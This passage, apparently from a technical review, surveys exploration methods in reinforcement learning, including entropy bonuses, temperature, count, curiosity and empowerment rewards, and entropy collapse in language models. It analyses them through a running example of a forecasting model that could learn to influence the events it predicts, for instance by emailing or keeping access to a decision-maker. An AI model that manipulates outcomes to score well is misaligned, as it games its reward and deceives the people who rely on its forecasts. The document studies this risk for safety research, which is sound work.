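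Cheng and colleagues found that token entropy is higher at words that steer an argument, such as "first", "because" and "however". After reinforcement learning, the sentences least like the original model's output also had higher entropy than the rest. These are correlations, and a uniform bonus also raises the entropy of filler words.

Extra randomness at each word also makes long plans harder to finish. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) reason in *TRE* that if a bonus moves a share ε of the probability to invalid tokens at every step, a text of T tokens stays coherent with probability (1 − ε)^T. If ε is 0.1%, 60% of texts stay coherent for 512 tokens but only 1.7% for 4,096. A 300-token email would stay coherent about 74% of the time. A bonus might therefore make a forecaster more likely to start an email but less likely to finish a persuasive one.

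Huang and colleagues tested the effect of length on a small Qwen model, with bonus weights from 0.0001 to 0.01. On maths problems, the smaller weights improved accuracy when the limit was 512 tokens, but every weight reduced it when the limit was 4,096. In Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, a weight of 0.01 reduced accuracy by 30 percentage points even at 32 tokens. At 512 tokens, the same weight reduced accuracy from 64% without a bonus to almost zero.

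One response is to calculate the bonus over only the model's most likely tokens. Huang and colleagues use either the top two tokens or the smallest set that holds 99% of the probability. This prevents the bonus from making nonsense tokens more likely, but it can also prevent it from making a lever more likely. In the example with 10,000 rare actions, the usual action holds 99% of the probability, so the 99% set would contain only that action and the bonus would be zero.

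Hu and colleagues instead try to vary whole lines of reasoning. During training, they add a random number from 1 to 10 to half of the prompts and reward the model for being confident once it has seen the number. They keep a weaker entropy bonus on the other prompts. They aim for different numbers to lead to different, coherent solutions. On the AIME 2024 maths competition, this raised average accuracy by 1.7 to 4.2 percentage points over standard GRPO, depending on the model. The method could help with a lever if one of the numbers led the model to a plan that used it. The experiments covered maths and code, where the model had no event to influence.

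### Sampling temperature

Raising the sampling temperature also makes a model's choices more varied. A temperature of t raises every probability to the power 1/t and rescales the results. For a single choice with no rewards learned, sampling the reference policy at a temperature of 1 + α/β gives exactly the policy that the entropy bonus favours. A temperature of 2 would produce the same 91-fold increase as setting α equal to β.

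Temperature changes how the program samples from the model's probabilities but doesn't change the model, so a developer can explore at a high temperature and deploy at a low one. Training with an entropy bonus changes the model, and the extra randomness remains after training unless something removes it. Chen and colleagues argue that in reinforcement learning for language models, temperature affects exploration more than bonuses do. *Enhancing Efficiency and Exploration in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) works out how far to adjust the temperature during training to scale the entropy by a chosen factor.

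The equivalence doesn't hold for longer texts, because standard temperature acts on each token separately. Slocum and colleagues compare it with training that acts like a temperature on whole responses, so that the most likely responses stay the most likely. They asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative. At a standard temperature of 1.4, one of the two stories they show turned into fragments of code and non-words. Both stories from the model with a whole-response temperature of 2 were readable.

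Cheng and colleagues add a term to the advantage of each sampled token that is larger where the model was uncertain. This resembles an entropy bonus, but they treat the term as a constant when they compute the gradient. The term strengthens the reinforcement of successful choices at uncertain points, which makes the model more confident there. If, at such a point, a forecaster took an action that influenced the outcome and scored well, the term would help it learn that action faster, but it would not directly raise the probability of an action that no rollout had contained.

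### Noise and the search for information

An entropy bonus takes no account of what the learner has yet to find out. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) shows this drawback with a simple problem. One action gives a reward of 1. Another gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, and the learner does not know which. All the others give slightly less than 1. A learner with many attempts ahead should try the unknown action once, because at worst it gets 3 less than the first action would give on that attempt, and at best it can get 1 more on every attempt from then on.

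A policy that balances expected reward against entropy will rarely try the unknown action. If that action's reward is equally likely to be 2 or −2, its expected reward is 0, well below the rest. With 10,000 actions, the policy would choose it about once in 27,000 attempts at a temperature of 1, and about once in 220 million at a temperature of 0.1. Thompson sampling, which does account for uncertainty, picks a possible world at random according to how likely it seems and acts as if that world were real. It would have a one-half chance of trying the unknown action on each attempt until it learned the action's reward.

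An email that might change a decision is an unknown action of this kind for a forecaster, and an entropy bonus gives it no priority over thousands of emails the forecaster already knows are pointless. O'Donoghue and colleagues accept that entropy-based methods perform well where exploration is not the main difficulty, which would include cases where the model already samples an action that influences outcomes fairly often.

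In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) make a similar objection to current language-model agents. Raising the temperature or generating many candidates changes how an agent samples from a fixed distribution but doesn't improve its predictions of how the world will respond. In their example, an agent studying a new material generates varied hypotheses and tests them in arbitrary order. A curious agent would instead predict the result of each possible experiment under its competing hypotheses and run the experiment that would best distinguish between those hypotheses.

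## How do count-based and curiosity rewards direct the search, and do they favour influence?

Unlike an entropy bonus, count-based and curiosity bonuses depend on where a model's choices lead, so they can favour an email that opens up a new situation over thousands that change nothing. At each step, the learner receives

reward = task reward + bonus

For an outcome-scored predictor, the task reward arrives once, after the event resolves. The bonus can arrive at every step before that.

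### Count bonuses and pseudo-counts

A count bonus pays more for states that the learner has visited less often. A state is the learner's situation at one moment, such as the web page it has open. The usual form is

bonus = β/√N

where N is the number of visits and β sets the size of the bonus. The first visit earns β, the fourth earns half as much and the hundredth a tenth. The square root comes from statistics: a learner's uncertainty about a state shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so the bonus is largest where the learner could be most wrong.

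Plain counting breaks down when nearly every state is new. Two screens of a video game rarely match pixel for pixel, so almost every count would be zero or one. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with an estimate called a pseudo-count. They trained a density model, which gives each screen a probability, and measured how much that probability rose after the model saw the screen once more. If the probability is ρ before the extra sighting and ρ′ after it, then

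pseudo-count = ρ(1 − ρ′) ÷ (ρ′ − ρ)

The formula comes from writing ρ as N/n and ρ′ as (N + 1)/(n + 1), so that one more sighting adds one to the count, and solving for N. A screen whose probability rises from 1% to 1.98% has a pseudo-count of 1. A screen whose probability rises from 50% to 50.5% has a pseudo-count of about 50, because one more sighting of a familiar screen barely changes the model.

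The density model generalises, so a new screen can be partly familiar if it resembles earlier ones. In the game Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, the pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero on the first crossing and grew with later ones, even though the cars were in different places each time.

Bellemare and colleagues got their largest improvement in Montezuma's Revenge, a game with long gaps between rewards. Most earlier agents had scored close to zero and left most of the first level's 24 rooms unexplored. With the bonus, an agent learned within 50 million frames to travel consistently through 15 of them.

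Their bonus was 0.05/√(pseudo-count + 0.01), which is 0.5 for a new screen, about 0.05 at a pseudo-count of 1 and 0.005 at 100. If a forecaster received this bonus for pulling the lever in the running example, the first bonus would be larger than the lever's 0.1925 improvement in average Brier reward, and the second would be about a quarter of it. After a hundred pulls the bonus would be negligible, but the lever would still improve accuracy each time.

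### Prediction error as a reward

A curiosity bonus usually comes from a second model that predicts what the learner will observe next. The worse the prediction, the larger the bonus. If this model predicts raw pixels, however, the learner can earn a bonus forever by watching leaves move in the wind. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, dealt with this by predicting a compressed description of each observation. Their method works as follows:

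1. An encoder turns each observation into a list of numbers, called features.
2. An inverse model compares the features before and after a step and guesses which action the agent took. Its mistakes train the encoder.
3. A forward model takes the earlier features and the action and predicts the later features.
4. The bonus is proportional to the squared distance between the predicted features and the actual ones.

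An encoder trained to identify the agent's actions has to keep whatever those actions change. It can drop the leaves, because their movement gives no clue about what the agent did.

Pathak and colleagues tested the method in a nine-room maze from the game Doom, where the only reward came from finding a vest. From 270 steps away, an agent without curiosity never learned to reach the vest, while the curious agent succeeded every time. From 350 steps away, the curious agent achieved a perfect score in 66% of runs. It still succeeded every time from 270 steps when the researchers covered 40% of its view with white noise, although the noise badly hurt a version that predicted pixels. When they replaced the curiosity bonus with random numbers, no agent reached the vest, so the gain came from what the bonus measured, not from extra variation in reward.

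In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) compute an exploration bonus without predicting future observations. They pass each observation through a neural network with fixed random weights and train a second network to reproduce the output. The bonus is the second network's error, which is high for unfamiliar observations because the network has trained on few examples like them.

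The paper lists four causes of prediction error: too little data, randomness in the thing being predicted, a model that is too limited, and training that fails to find the best fit. Only a lack of data indicates novelty. The fixed network always gives the same output for the same input, which removes the randomness, and the second network can in principle copy it exactly.

Burda and colleagues changed only the prediction problem in their random-network agent, so that its bonus came from predicting the next observation. In Montezuma's Revenge, the modified agent went back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random, so no model could predict whether one more step would take it through the doorway. The modified agent averaged 400 points, compared with 2,497 for an agent with no bonus and 8,152 for the random-network agent. The best random-network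 agents often found 22 of the 24 rooms.

### Information gain and empowerment

Information gain measures how much an observation changes the learner's beliefs. The learner assigns a probability to each of several hypotheses, and the bonus is the divergence between its new probabilities and its old ones.

Suppose a forecaster knows that an event has a 60% chance if left alone. It thinks that an email is equally likely to raise the chance to 95% or to do nothing. After an email, it therefore expects the event with probability 77.5%. The average information gain from sending one email and seeing the outcome is

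H(0.775) − ½H(0.95) − ½H(0.60) = 0.097

where H is the entropy of a yes-or-no event, in natural logarithms. Leaving the event alone gains nothing, because the forecaster already knows what would happen. Information gain therefore favours this email over ones that the forecaster knows are pointless.

The forecaster also can't expect to gain more than 0.69 in total, the entropy of its initial beliefs, however many emails it sends. The bonus rewards finding out whether the lever works, then stops. It also doesn't help the learner discover a lever that none of its hypotheses include.

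Bellemare and colleagues note that information gain is often impractical to compute for complex density models. For a broad class of these models, they prove that information gain never exceeds 1/√(pseudo-count), so the count bonus encourages at least as much exploration as information gain would.

Empowerment measures how much control the agent has. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, define it by supposing that the agent chooses a sequence of actions in advance and looks only at the final observation. Empowerment is the most information that this observation could carry about the actions.

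In the running example, the actions are emailing or not, and the observation is whether the event happens. Empowerment is the maximum mutual information between the two, about 0.099 nats here, which the forecaster reaches by emailing 56% of the time. It would be 0.69 if the email completely determined whether the event happened, and zero if the email had no effect. An empowerment bonus therefore directly rewards the ability to influence the outcome, whether or not the learner uses it. A forecaster could earn the bonus by gaining and keeping access to the person who makes the decision. The Brier score would then reward using that access to influence the event.

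### Levers that take several steps

Suppose a lever requires ten correct choices in a row, with four options each time. A learner that chooses at random gets all ten right about once in a million attempts (1 in 4^10). An entropy bonus can't improve on that, because even the strongest one only makes the four options equally likely.

A count bonus rewards each new step. Suppose a wrong choice ends the attempt, and the learner always returns to the furthest point it has reached and tries a new option there. It then makes 1.5 wrong choices per step on average, so it completes the chain in about 16 attempts and never needs more than 31.

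Policy-gradient training can build up the chain in the same way, but more slowly, because it has to sample each step often enough to make it reliable. Once the model makes each of the first nine choices correctly 90% of the time, it completes the chain in about one attempt in ten, even if it still guesses at the last step.

*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) shows how this difference grows with the length of the chain. In its example, a diver starts at the top left of a grid with N rows and N columns and moves down one row at each step, either to the left or to the right. Only N consecutive moves to the right will open a chest at the bottom, which holds either treasure, with a reward of 1, or a bomb, with a reward of −1. Each move to the right also carries a small penalty. The diver does not know at first which button means "right", and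 this can differ from square to square.

| How the diver explores | Episodes needed | With N = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Presses buttons at random | about 2^N | about 10^15 |
| Values only what the next move will reveal | may never learn | – |
| Assumes there is treasure until proved wrong | at most N | 50 |
| Uses Thompson sampling to pick one plausible world per episode | about 2N | 100 |

The diver who values only immediate information gets stuck after learning which button means "right" in the first square, because pressing it again incurs a penalty and reveals nothing until later. Osband and colleagues use the term deep exploration for methods that also assign value to the later discoveries an action makes possible. An earlier paper, *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2014), likewise concluded that efficient exploration must stay consistent over several steps.

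A count-based or curiosity bonus can favour influence if training credits each action with the bonuses that follow it. For example, a forecaster would get credit for opening an address book if it went on to find new pages there.

#### Where the bonus stops helping

The saving depends on wrong turns leading to familiar places or dead ends. The diver's grid has only 2,500 squares when N is 50, although about 10^15 paths run through it. If every wrong choice in the ten-step chain led somewhere new, there would be about 1.4 million places to visit, and a novelty bonus would reward visiting any of them. Text is more like this second case. Osband and colleagues say that density-based bonuses work well only when the density model's measure of similarity suits the task. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) considers plain counting unsuited to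 the huge number of possible responses.

The learner also receives the bonus only after it has reached the new state. In the earlier example, where the lever is one of 10,000 rare actions, a learner that always chose the least-tried action would find the lever within about 10,000 attempts. A policy gradient can't look up which actions are untried, so it can only lower the probability of familiar actions as their bonus fades, which slightly raises the probability of all the others.

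Pathak and colleagues ran into this problem in Super Mario Bros. An agent trained only on curiosity crossed more than 30% of the first level, learning to dodge and kill enemies on the way, but it couldn't get past a pit that required an exact sequence of 15 to 20 key presses. Every failed jump ended in the pit, so the agent had no evidence that the level continued beyond it.

Persuading someone by email may be similar. Finding the address, opening the email tool and starting a draft each produce a new observation that could earn a bonus. The wording of the message produces no new observation until a reply arrives, so the model would have to learn to persuade some other way, such as from its original training on human text.

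Exploration bonuses also struggle with plans that require giving up an immediate reward. To finish the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to save two keys for the final doors instead of using them on doors that reward the player sooner. Burda and colleagues' random-network agent rarely found this strategy. They conclude that their bonus is enough for exploring short-term decisions, such as whether to touch an object, but not for coordinated decisions over a long period.

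### Does the bonus itself pay for influence?

Pathak and colleagues divide what an agent observes into things it can control, things it can't control but that can affect it, and things that fit neither description. They want the features used to compute the curiosity bonus to capture the first two kinds and ignore the third. A forecaster using this method could earn a bonus from a committee that replied to its emails, but probably not from a distant earthquake. The bonus would then direct the search towards events the forecaster might be able to change.

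However, the inverse model only compares consecutive observations. It would learn to represent a reply that arrived at the next step, but training does little to make it represent a decision announced weeks later. This form of curiosity favours actions whose effects show up quickly, and many actions that influence outcomes would take longer to show an effect.

Evidence that focusing on what the agent can control improves exploration is also modest. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), agents played 48 Atari games with curiosity as their only reward. Features trained to identify actions led to higher game scores than random features in 55% of the games. Agents with the action-trained features beat a randomly acting agent in 75% of the games, compared with 70% for agents with random features.

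The curious agents still learned to control their surroundings, because control gave them new things to see. In Breakout, the player hits a ball into a wall of bricks. The agents got no reward for staying alive or scoring points, but they kept the ball in play because the pattern of broken bricks became more complicated with every hit, and losing would have brought back the familiar starting wall.

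#### A television with a remote control

The same study tested what happens when an agent can produce surprises for itself. The researchers placed a television in a nine-room maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. The agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a distant room, plus a curiosity bonus. Curious agents typically learned to reach the room every time when there was no television. Adding the television slowed learning drastically, although some agents eventually reached the room consistently.

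The reason is that even a perfect model of a random process makes errors. If the bonus is the surprise at each observation, its average can't fall below the entropy of the next observation. Changing the channel therefore keeps earning the agent a bonus after it has learned all it can about the television. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) points out that features trained to identify actions don't solve this, because they filter out only noise unrelated to the agent, and here the agent's own action causes the noise.

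Changing the channel is a kind of influence, but the agent earns the bonus because the result is random. If the remote control switched reliably between two known channels, the forward model would soon predict both and the bonus would disappear. An outcome lever that makes an event almost certain is more like this reliable remote control. A prediction-error bonus might lead a forecaster to try the lever a few times, but not to keep using it.

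One long-standing remedy is to reward learning progress, the rate at which prediction errors shrink. Amayuelas and colleagues describe this as a shift from what surprises an agent to what it is coming to understand. Random channels produce no progress, so they provide no lasting reward. A lever would provide a bonus only while the forecaster was still learning what the lever did.

#### An alarm and a responsive display

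Viteri and colleagues compare several of these rewards in a single environment. A machine has an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay or never ring. At the start, the agent permanently chooses one of two modes. In inspection mode, the machine reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then turns off its display. In play mode, the machine doesn't reveal this but keeps the display on. The agent's button presses determine whether the display shows a high or low digit, and a fair coin determines its colour. The agent already knows how the display works, so it learns nothing from playing with it. In both modes, the agent can observe the alarm but can't affect it.

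| Reward | Mode chosen by the best policies | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Count bonus, over 64 steps or more | Play | The display keeps producing a variety of observations |
| Surprise, with later rewards discounted | Play | The coin never becomes predictable |
| Empowerment | Play | The buttons control the digit |
| Information gain, over a fixed time or discounted | Inspection | It answers half of the agent's question at once |

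The result for information gain depends on the agent's time horizon and discounting. Over an unlimited period with no discount, both modes give an average of two bits about the alarm, so the reward doesn't favour either. Two other rewards for learning, based on how far the agent's beliefs moved, also failed in a separate example with four unknown facts. They favoured learning three of the facts one by one over learning all four at once.

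These results concern the policies that would earn the most from each reward. They don't show what a trained agent would do, because training might never find those policies. Viteri and colleagues say they make no claim about performance during training.

Empowerment is the only one of these rewards that favours the display because the display responds to the agent. The surprise reward comes from the coin, so the agent would earn as much from a display that changed colour on its own. The count bonus rewards variety, and the buttons help only because they produce more of it. Empowerment therefore leads a forecaster most directly from exploration to influence. A forecaster with a large empowerment bonus might prefer to keep a conversation open with a decision-maker rather than read a document that revealed the decision.

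### Curiosity against accuracy

The Brier score and a surprise bonus pull in opposite directions if both apply to the event that the model is forecasting. Suppose the forecast always equals the event's true chance, q. The average Brier reward is then −q(1 − q). If the bonus is η times the surprise at the outcome, its average is ηH(q), where H is again the entropy. Together they give

average reward = −q(1 − q) + ηH(q)

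The accuracy term favours certain outcomes, and the surprise term favours uncertain ones. The table shows the total for different values of η.

| Event's chance | η = 0 | η = 0.2 | η = 0.4 | η = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.250 | −0.111 | 0.027 | 0.166 |
| 60% | −0.240 | −0.105 | 0.029 | 0.164 |
| 95% | −0.048 | −0.008 | 0.032 | 0.072 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A coin flip scores −0.25 + 0.693η and certainty scores 0, so the coin flip scores higher when η exceeds about 0.36. The lever in the running example, which raises the event's chance from 60% to 95%, improves the score as long as η is below about 0.41. Once η reaches 0.5, a 50% chance scores higher than any other, and a forecaster would gain from a lever that made the event harder to predict.

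Smaller bonuses hardly change which probability the forecaster gains most by aiming for. At η = 0.2, the best probability is about 0.7% or 99.3%, so the outcome is still almost certain. When η is between 0.36 and 0.5, the best probability is closer to 50% but doesn't reach it. At η = 0.4, for example, it is about 14% or 86%.

Developers would probably start with a small weight. In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues gave curiosity a weight of 0.01 and the game's own reward a weight of 1, and the bonus improved scores in four of five games with rare rewards. These weights are not directly comparable with η, because the curiosity bonus measured errors in predicted features and the agent collected it at every step, whereas a forecaster sees the final outcome only once.

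The conflict with accuracy also depends on what the bonus covers. A bonus for surprising web pages and email replies, but not for a surprising final outcome, could lead a forecaster to find a way to influence the event without discouraging it from making the event certain. Count bonuses, random-network bonuses and information gain also shrink as the learner gains experience, so any conflict is mostly temporary.

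The bonus can take a long time to fade, though. Burda and colleagues noticed that once their random-network agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often began to interact with dangerous objects, jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. They suggest that these moments stay rare in the agent's experience because they are hard to reach. When an agent can gain little more from the task, even a small remaining bonus can determine what it does.

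### Agents that reduce surprise

*SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) reverses the curiosity reward. Its agent fits a density model to the states it has seen in the current episode. The reward for each new state is the logarithm of the probability the model gave that state, so familiar states earn more than surprising ones. An outcome-scored predictor has a similar incentive to make its world predictable.

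Agents rewarded only for familiar states learned to control their surroundings. In Tetris, where falling blocks gradually fill the screen, they cleared rows and played almost perfectly, because a nearly empty board stays familiar. In Doom they dodged fireballs, and a simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff. Agents that sought novelty instead built ever more varied piles of blocks in Tetris and made the humanoid jump off the cliff.

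Adding a novelty bonus to the surprise-reducing agents helped in some tasks. In one maze, enemies chased the agent, and the doors to a safe room were in different places each time. The agent didn't explore enough to reach the room until the researchers added a count bonus. It then learned to search for the doors, accepting more surprise early in the episode in return for much less later. A novelty bonus also improved the humanoid's walk on a treadmill. The bonus made no difference on the cliff, or on a pedestal where objects struck the humanoid, because the agent already found good strategies there without it.

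The two rewards can work together because they cover different periods. The novelty bonus compares a state with everything the agent has seen during training, so it fades as the agent explores. The surprise penalty resets each episode, so it still rewards the safe room after the novelty bonus has faded.

Of these experiments, this one is the closest to a predictor searching for actions that influence the outcomes it predicts. It shows that a novelty bonus can help an agent discover how to make its world more predictable, and that the bonus matters most when the agent would not have discovered this without it. However, the agents made no explicit forecasts for anyone, and they received a reward for predictability at every step. A forecaster that receives one score per event gets much less guidance from its task reward, so it would depend more on the bonus to discover a sequence of actions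 that influences the event.

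## How is exploration kept up in language models, and how far does it reach?

A language model usually starts reinforcement learning with varied responses and loses much of that variety as training goes on. Researchers call an early, rapid loss of variety entropy collapse. If no rollout has yet contained a rare action that influences the outcome, a collapse can make that action too unlikely to be discovered. For example, if a collapse doubled the log-odds of every choice the model makes, a choice with a 1% chance would drop to about 0.01%, and an action that required three such choices would go from one in a million to about one in a trillion.

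Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantile Advantage Estimation*, use an approximation that shows where the loss comes from. For one small update,

change in entropy ≈ −η × Cov(log π(y), π(y)A(y))

where y is a response, A(y) is its advantage, η is the size of the step and the covariance runs over the responses the model might write. Entropy falls when the responses that the model already favours also have high advantages. This is the usual case once a model is fairly good at a task.

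Cheng and colleagues measured the size of the effect in a maths model, with and without a safeguard against collapse. The safeguard was a looser limit on how fast tokens can gain probability. After 2,000 training steps, the average entropy per token was 0.03 without the safeguard, equivalent to choosing evenly among 1.03 tokens, and 0.34 with it, equivalent to about 1.4 tokens.

### The remedies and their side effects

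An entropy bonus is the oldest way to keep up exploration, but its effect is hard to predict. In *Magistral*, Rastogi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) describe how the company Mistral trained its first reasoning models. They tested the same bonus weight on two datasets, using a model with 3 billion parameters. Entropy fell despite the bonus when the data contained only maths problems, but rose sharply when the data contained both maths and code.

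Part of the reason may be that Mistral trained without a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Without that penalty (β = 0), the best policy under an entropy bonus gives equal probability to all actions that earn equal reward, so only the task reward keeps useless tokens rare. Code may also offer more interchangeable choices, such as variable names, and the task reward doesn't favour any of them. Whatever the cause, a bonus weight that suits maths problems may be far too strong or too weak for a forecaster.

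*Magistral* instead raised the upper clipping limit, a remedy taken from DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO. Clipping compares a token's probability under the current policy with its probability when the model sampled it. Once the probability of a token in a successful rollout has grown by a set proportion, often 20%, that rollout stops pushing it higher. A token sampled at 1% reaches this limit at 1.2%, while a token sampled at 90% never reaches it, because its probability can't exceed 100%. The limit therefore restricts rare tokens more than common ones.

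Mistral moved the limit to between 26% and 28% during training, and to 30% for a smaller model that started with less varied responses. In the 3-billion-parameter tests, the looser limit kept entropy up on maths and let it decline gently on the mixed data.

The difference between a 20% and a 28% limit compounds over many batches. If every batch contained a rare token and raised its probability by the full limit, the token would take about 51 batches to go from 10^-5 to 10% at the 20% limit and about 38 at the 28% limit. The probability of a lever made of three rare choices can grow faster, by a factor of up to 1.7 per batch at 20% and 2.1 at 28%, because the limit applies to each choice separately. A looser limit speeds up the spread of a lever after discovery but has no direct effect on a token that no rollout has contained, whereas an entropy bonus can also make discovery more likely.

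Loosening the limit can also push entropy too high. Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DAPO and saw entropy jump between steps 10 and 80. It stayed high and erratic after step 100, while accuracy stopped improving. Early on, the words at which the model was most uncertain included "wait" and "perhaps", which often introduce a second thought. By step 80, they were mostly formulaic words such as "so" and "let". The model was still making random choices, but fewer of them led to a different line of argument.

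Most of the rise came from responses with negative advantages. Wu and colleagues therefore used a quantile of the group's rewards as the baseline instead of the average. At their setting for pass/fail tasks, the baseline is 0 when at most 60% of the group succeeds and 1 otherwise. Training then only reinforces successes on hard questions and only discourages failures on easy ones, because the other responses have zero advantage.

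In a pass/fail task, this would give a lone success in a group of 16 an advantage of 4.1, slightly more than the 3.9 under GRPO. But on questions the model already answers well, a rollout that used a lever would get no reinforcement.

#### Entropy terms in the advantage

Cheng and colleagues add a term to the advantage of uncertain tokens and cap it at half the size of the original advantage, so it can't turn a penalty into a reward. The term can raise a token's advantage from 1 to at most 1.5 in a successful rollout, and from −1 to at most −0.5 in a failed one.

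Their method shows that entropy tracks exploration only loosely. After 2,000 steps, the model trained with the extra term had an entropy of 0.17, half that of the model without it, yet it wrote longer answers and checked its own work more often. With GRPO on a general-purpose model, the term raised average accuracy on the AIME 2025 competition from 10.7% to 11.8%. With an ordinary entropy bonus instead, accuracy was 9.3% and entropy jumped after step 1,500.

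#### Restarting from before a collapse

Developers can also let variety collapse and then go back. In *Long-MDR*, Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a research agent that searches the web and inspects images over as many as 75 rounds of tool use. They argue that losing variety does more damage in a long task, because an early choice about which source to trust or which person to look up determines what the agent can find later.

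Under one rule, a fall in entropy counts as a collapse only if the task reward has also stopped improving. After a collapse, training restarts from a checkpoint saved before it, with a larger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate. In the reported run, the restarted branch recovered its entropy and did better in validation than the original branch.

The restart changed the bonus and the learning rate together, so the result doesn't show which one helped. The best validation score, 42.3%, came from a test that allowed 75 rounds of tool use. With a limit of 50, the model scored 35.7% on the same benchmark. The new bonus weight was 0.005, the same value that led Jiang and colleagues' maths model to write nonsense by step 40. Tai and colleagues report five steps of the restarted branch, too few to rule out a similar failure later.

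Long tasks also limit exploration because each attempt takes more time. Tai and colleagues collected 512 rollouts per step, which took about 25 minutes on average from step 6 onwards. The 25 steps leading to the final model therefore produced 12,800 rollouts. An action that influences outcomes would need a probability of about 8 × 10^-5 per rollout to have a 64% chance of appearing at least once, roughly 80 times what it would need in a run with a million rollouts.

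### Entropy eruptions in agents

Agents that use tools can become more random without any bonus. Li, Im and Li (2026) trained agents to do household chores in a text game and to shop on a simulated website in *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*. Entropy fell at first, as the agents learned to write tool calls in the correct format. It then rose sharply, fell slowly and rose sharply again, often several times in one run.

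They trace the eruptions to similarities between good and bad rollouts. Two attempts at buying a shirt may contain nearly the same searches and clicks even though only one ends with the right shirt. When training makes the failed attempt less likely, it also makes the successful one less likely, because both depend on much the same internal representations. For a group of rollouts with advantages A_j,

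change in the group's average log-probability ∝ Σ A_j c_j

where c_j measures how closely the update for rollout j lines up with the updates for the whole group. If the failed rollouts line up with the rest more closely than the successful ones do, the sum is negative and the group as a whole loses probability. That probability goes to responses outside the group, and the policy flattens. The agent then samples more varied rollouts, which resemble one another less, so the successful ones can recover until the policy narrows again.

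This account is consistent with Wu and colleagues' finding that penalties for failed responses drive entropy up. It also suggests that a forecasting agent with tools would go through periods of unplanned exploration. Much of it would be useless. During eruptions, the shopping agents repeated sentences more often and selected product options that were not on the page. An agent in this state might send an email it would not normally send, but the email might not make much sense.

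Li and colleagues reduced the eruptions by adding a training term that pushes the representations of successful and failed rollouts apart. With this term, the success rate of a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO rose by 2.8 percentage points on the chores and 3.1 on the shopping task, and a Llama model whose success rate had collapsed to 0% in training reached 79.7%.

### Rewards for novelty

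Entropy methods vary a model's choices without regard to what it has already tried. Researchers have also adapted count-based and curiosity rewards to language models, and have had to decide what counts as new. It could be unusual words, an unusual line of reasoning or a new effect on the world. Of these, only a bonus for new effects would directly reward a forecaster for gaining influence.

#### Surprising words

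*CDE* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2025) rewards a model for responses to which it assigns low probability. The bonus is the average of −log π(token) over the tokens in a response, which is the logarithm of the response's perplexity. Unlike entropy, it depends on which tokens the model sampled. If a model gives one word a 90% chance, the entropy at that point is the same whichever word it writes, but the bonus is larger if it writes an unlikely one.

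The total reward is

task reward + ω × min(|task reward|/κ, α × bonus)

where κ caps the bonus at a fraction of the task reward, α scales it and ω shrinks during training. The cap stops a wrong answer from becoming profitable just because its wording is strange. Among correct answers, the bonus favours the unfamiliar ones, and among wrong answers it leaves the confident ones with the largest penalties.

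On a 4-billion-parameter model, the bonus raised average accuracy from about 21% to about 23.5% on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, but only when it faded. Across four maths benchmarks, average accuracy was 48.2% with either no bonus or a constant one, and 50.6% with a bonus that started strong and then dropped sharply.

The cap on the bonus would need changing for a forecaster rewarded with the negative Brier score, because the cap depends on the absolute value of the reward, which is larger for worse forecasts. A 60% forecast of an event that doesn't happen scores −0.36 and a 95% forecast of one that does scores −0.0025, so the worse forecast could receive a bonus 144 times as large.

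Perplexity also gives little weight to a single unusual decision. An action with a probability of one in a million adds 13.8 to a response's total surprise, but only 0.014 to the average over 1,000 tokens. Twenty 50/50 choices between two synonyms would add as much. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* raises the related objection that a model can earn rewards for surprising words by writing incoherent text.

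#### Disagreement about the reward

Dai and colleagues test another bonus for training with a critic, a model that estimates the final reward from a partly written response. They give the critic several output heads and train each on a different sample of the rollouts. The bonus is the standard deviation of the heads' estimates, which tends to be large where the critic has seen few similar responses. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions, this standard deviation approximates a count-based bonus. With 16 heads, accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 17.5% to 20.0%.

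This bonus measures the novelty of a partial response by how uncertain its reward is. It could encourage the model to try a lever in a way that the perplexity bonus can't. If few rollouts contained an email to a decision-maker, the heads might predict different rewards for such a rollout, and the model would get a bonus for sending the email. But the bonus would be for uncertainty about the reward, so the model would get it whether or not the email changed the decision.

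#### Counts over reasoning

Dai and colleagues also tried simply counting similar responses. They converted each response into a list of numbers and sorted the lists into cells, but most landed in the same cell or neighbouring ones, so the counts barely distinguished one line of reasoning from another.

*Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimates visit counts without using cells, through a method called MERCI. Each time the model reaches a point in its reasoning, the program flips 20 virtual coins and records +1 or −1 for each. A separate network learns to predict the flips. Because they are random, the best it can do is predict their average over all visits to that point. After one visit, each average is +1 or −1, so its square is 1. After n visits, the squared average is about 1/n. A smaller prediction therefore indicates that the model has been somewhere similar more often.

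The program then keeps only the most novel stretches of each response, discards content it classifies as irrelevant, and caps the bonus relative to the original advantage. On AIME 2025, average accuracy rose from 11.2% to 13.4% with GRPO and from 16.5% to 18.4% with DAPO.

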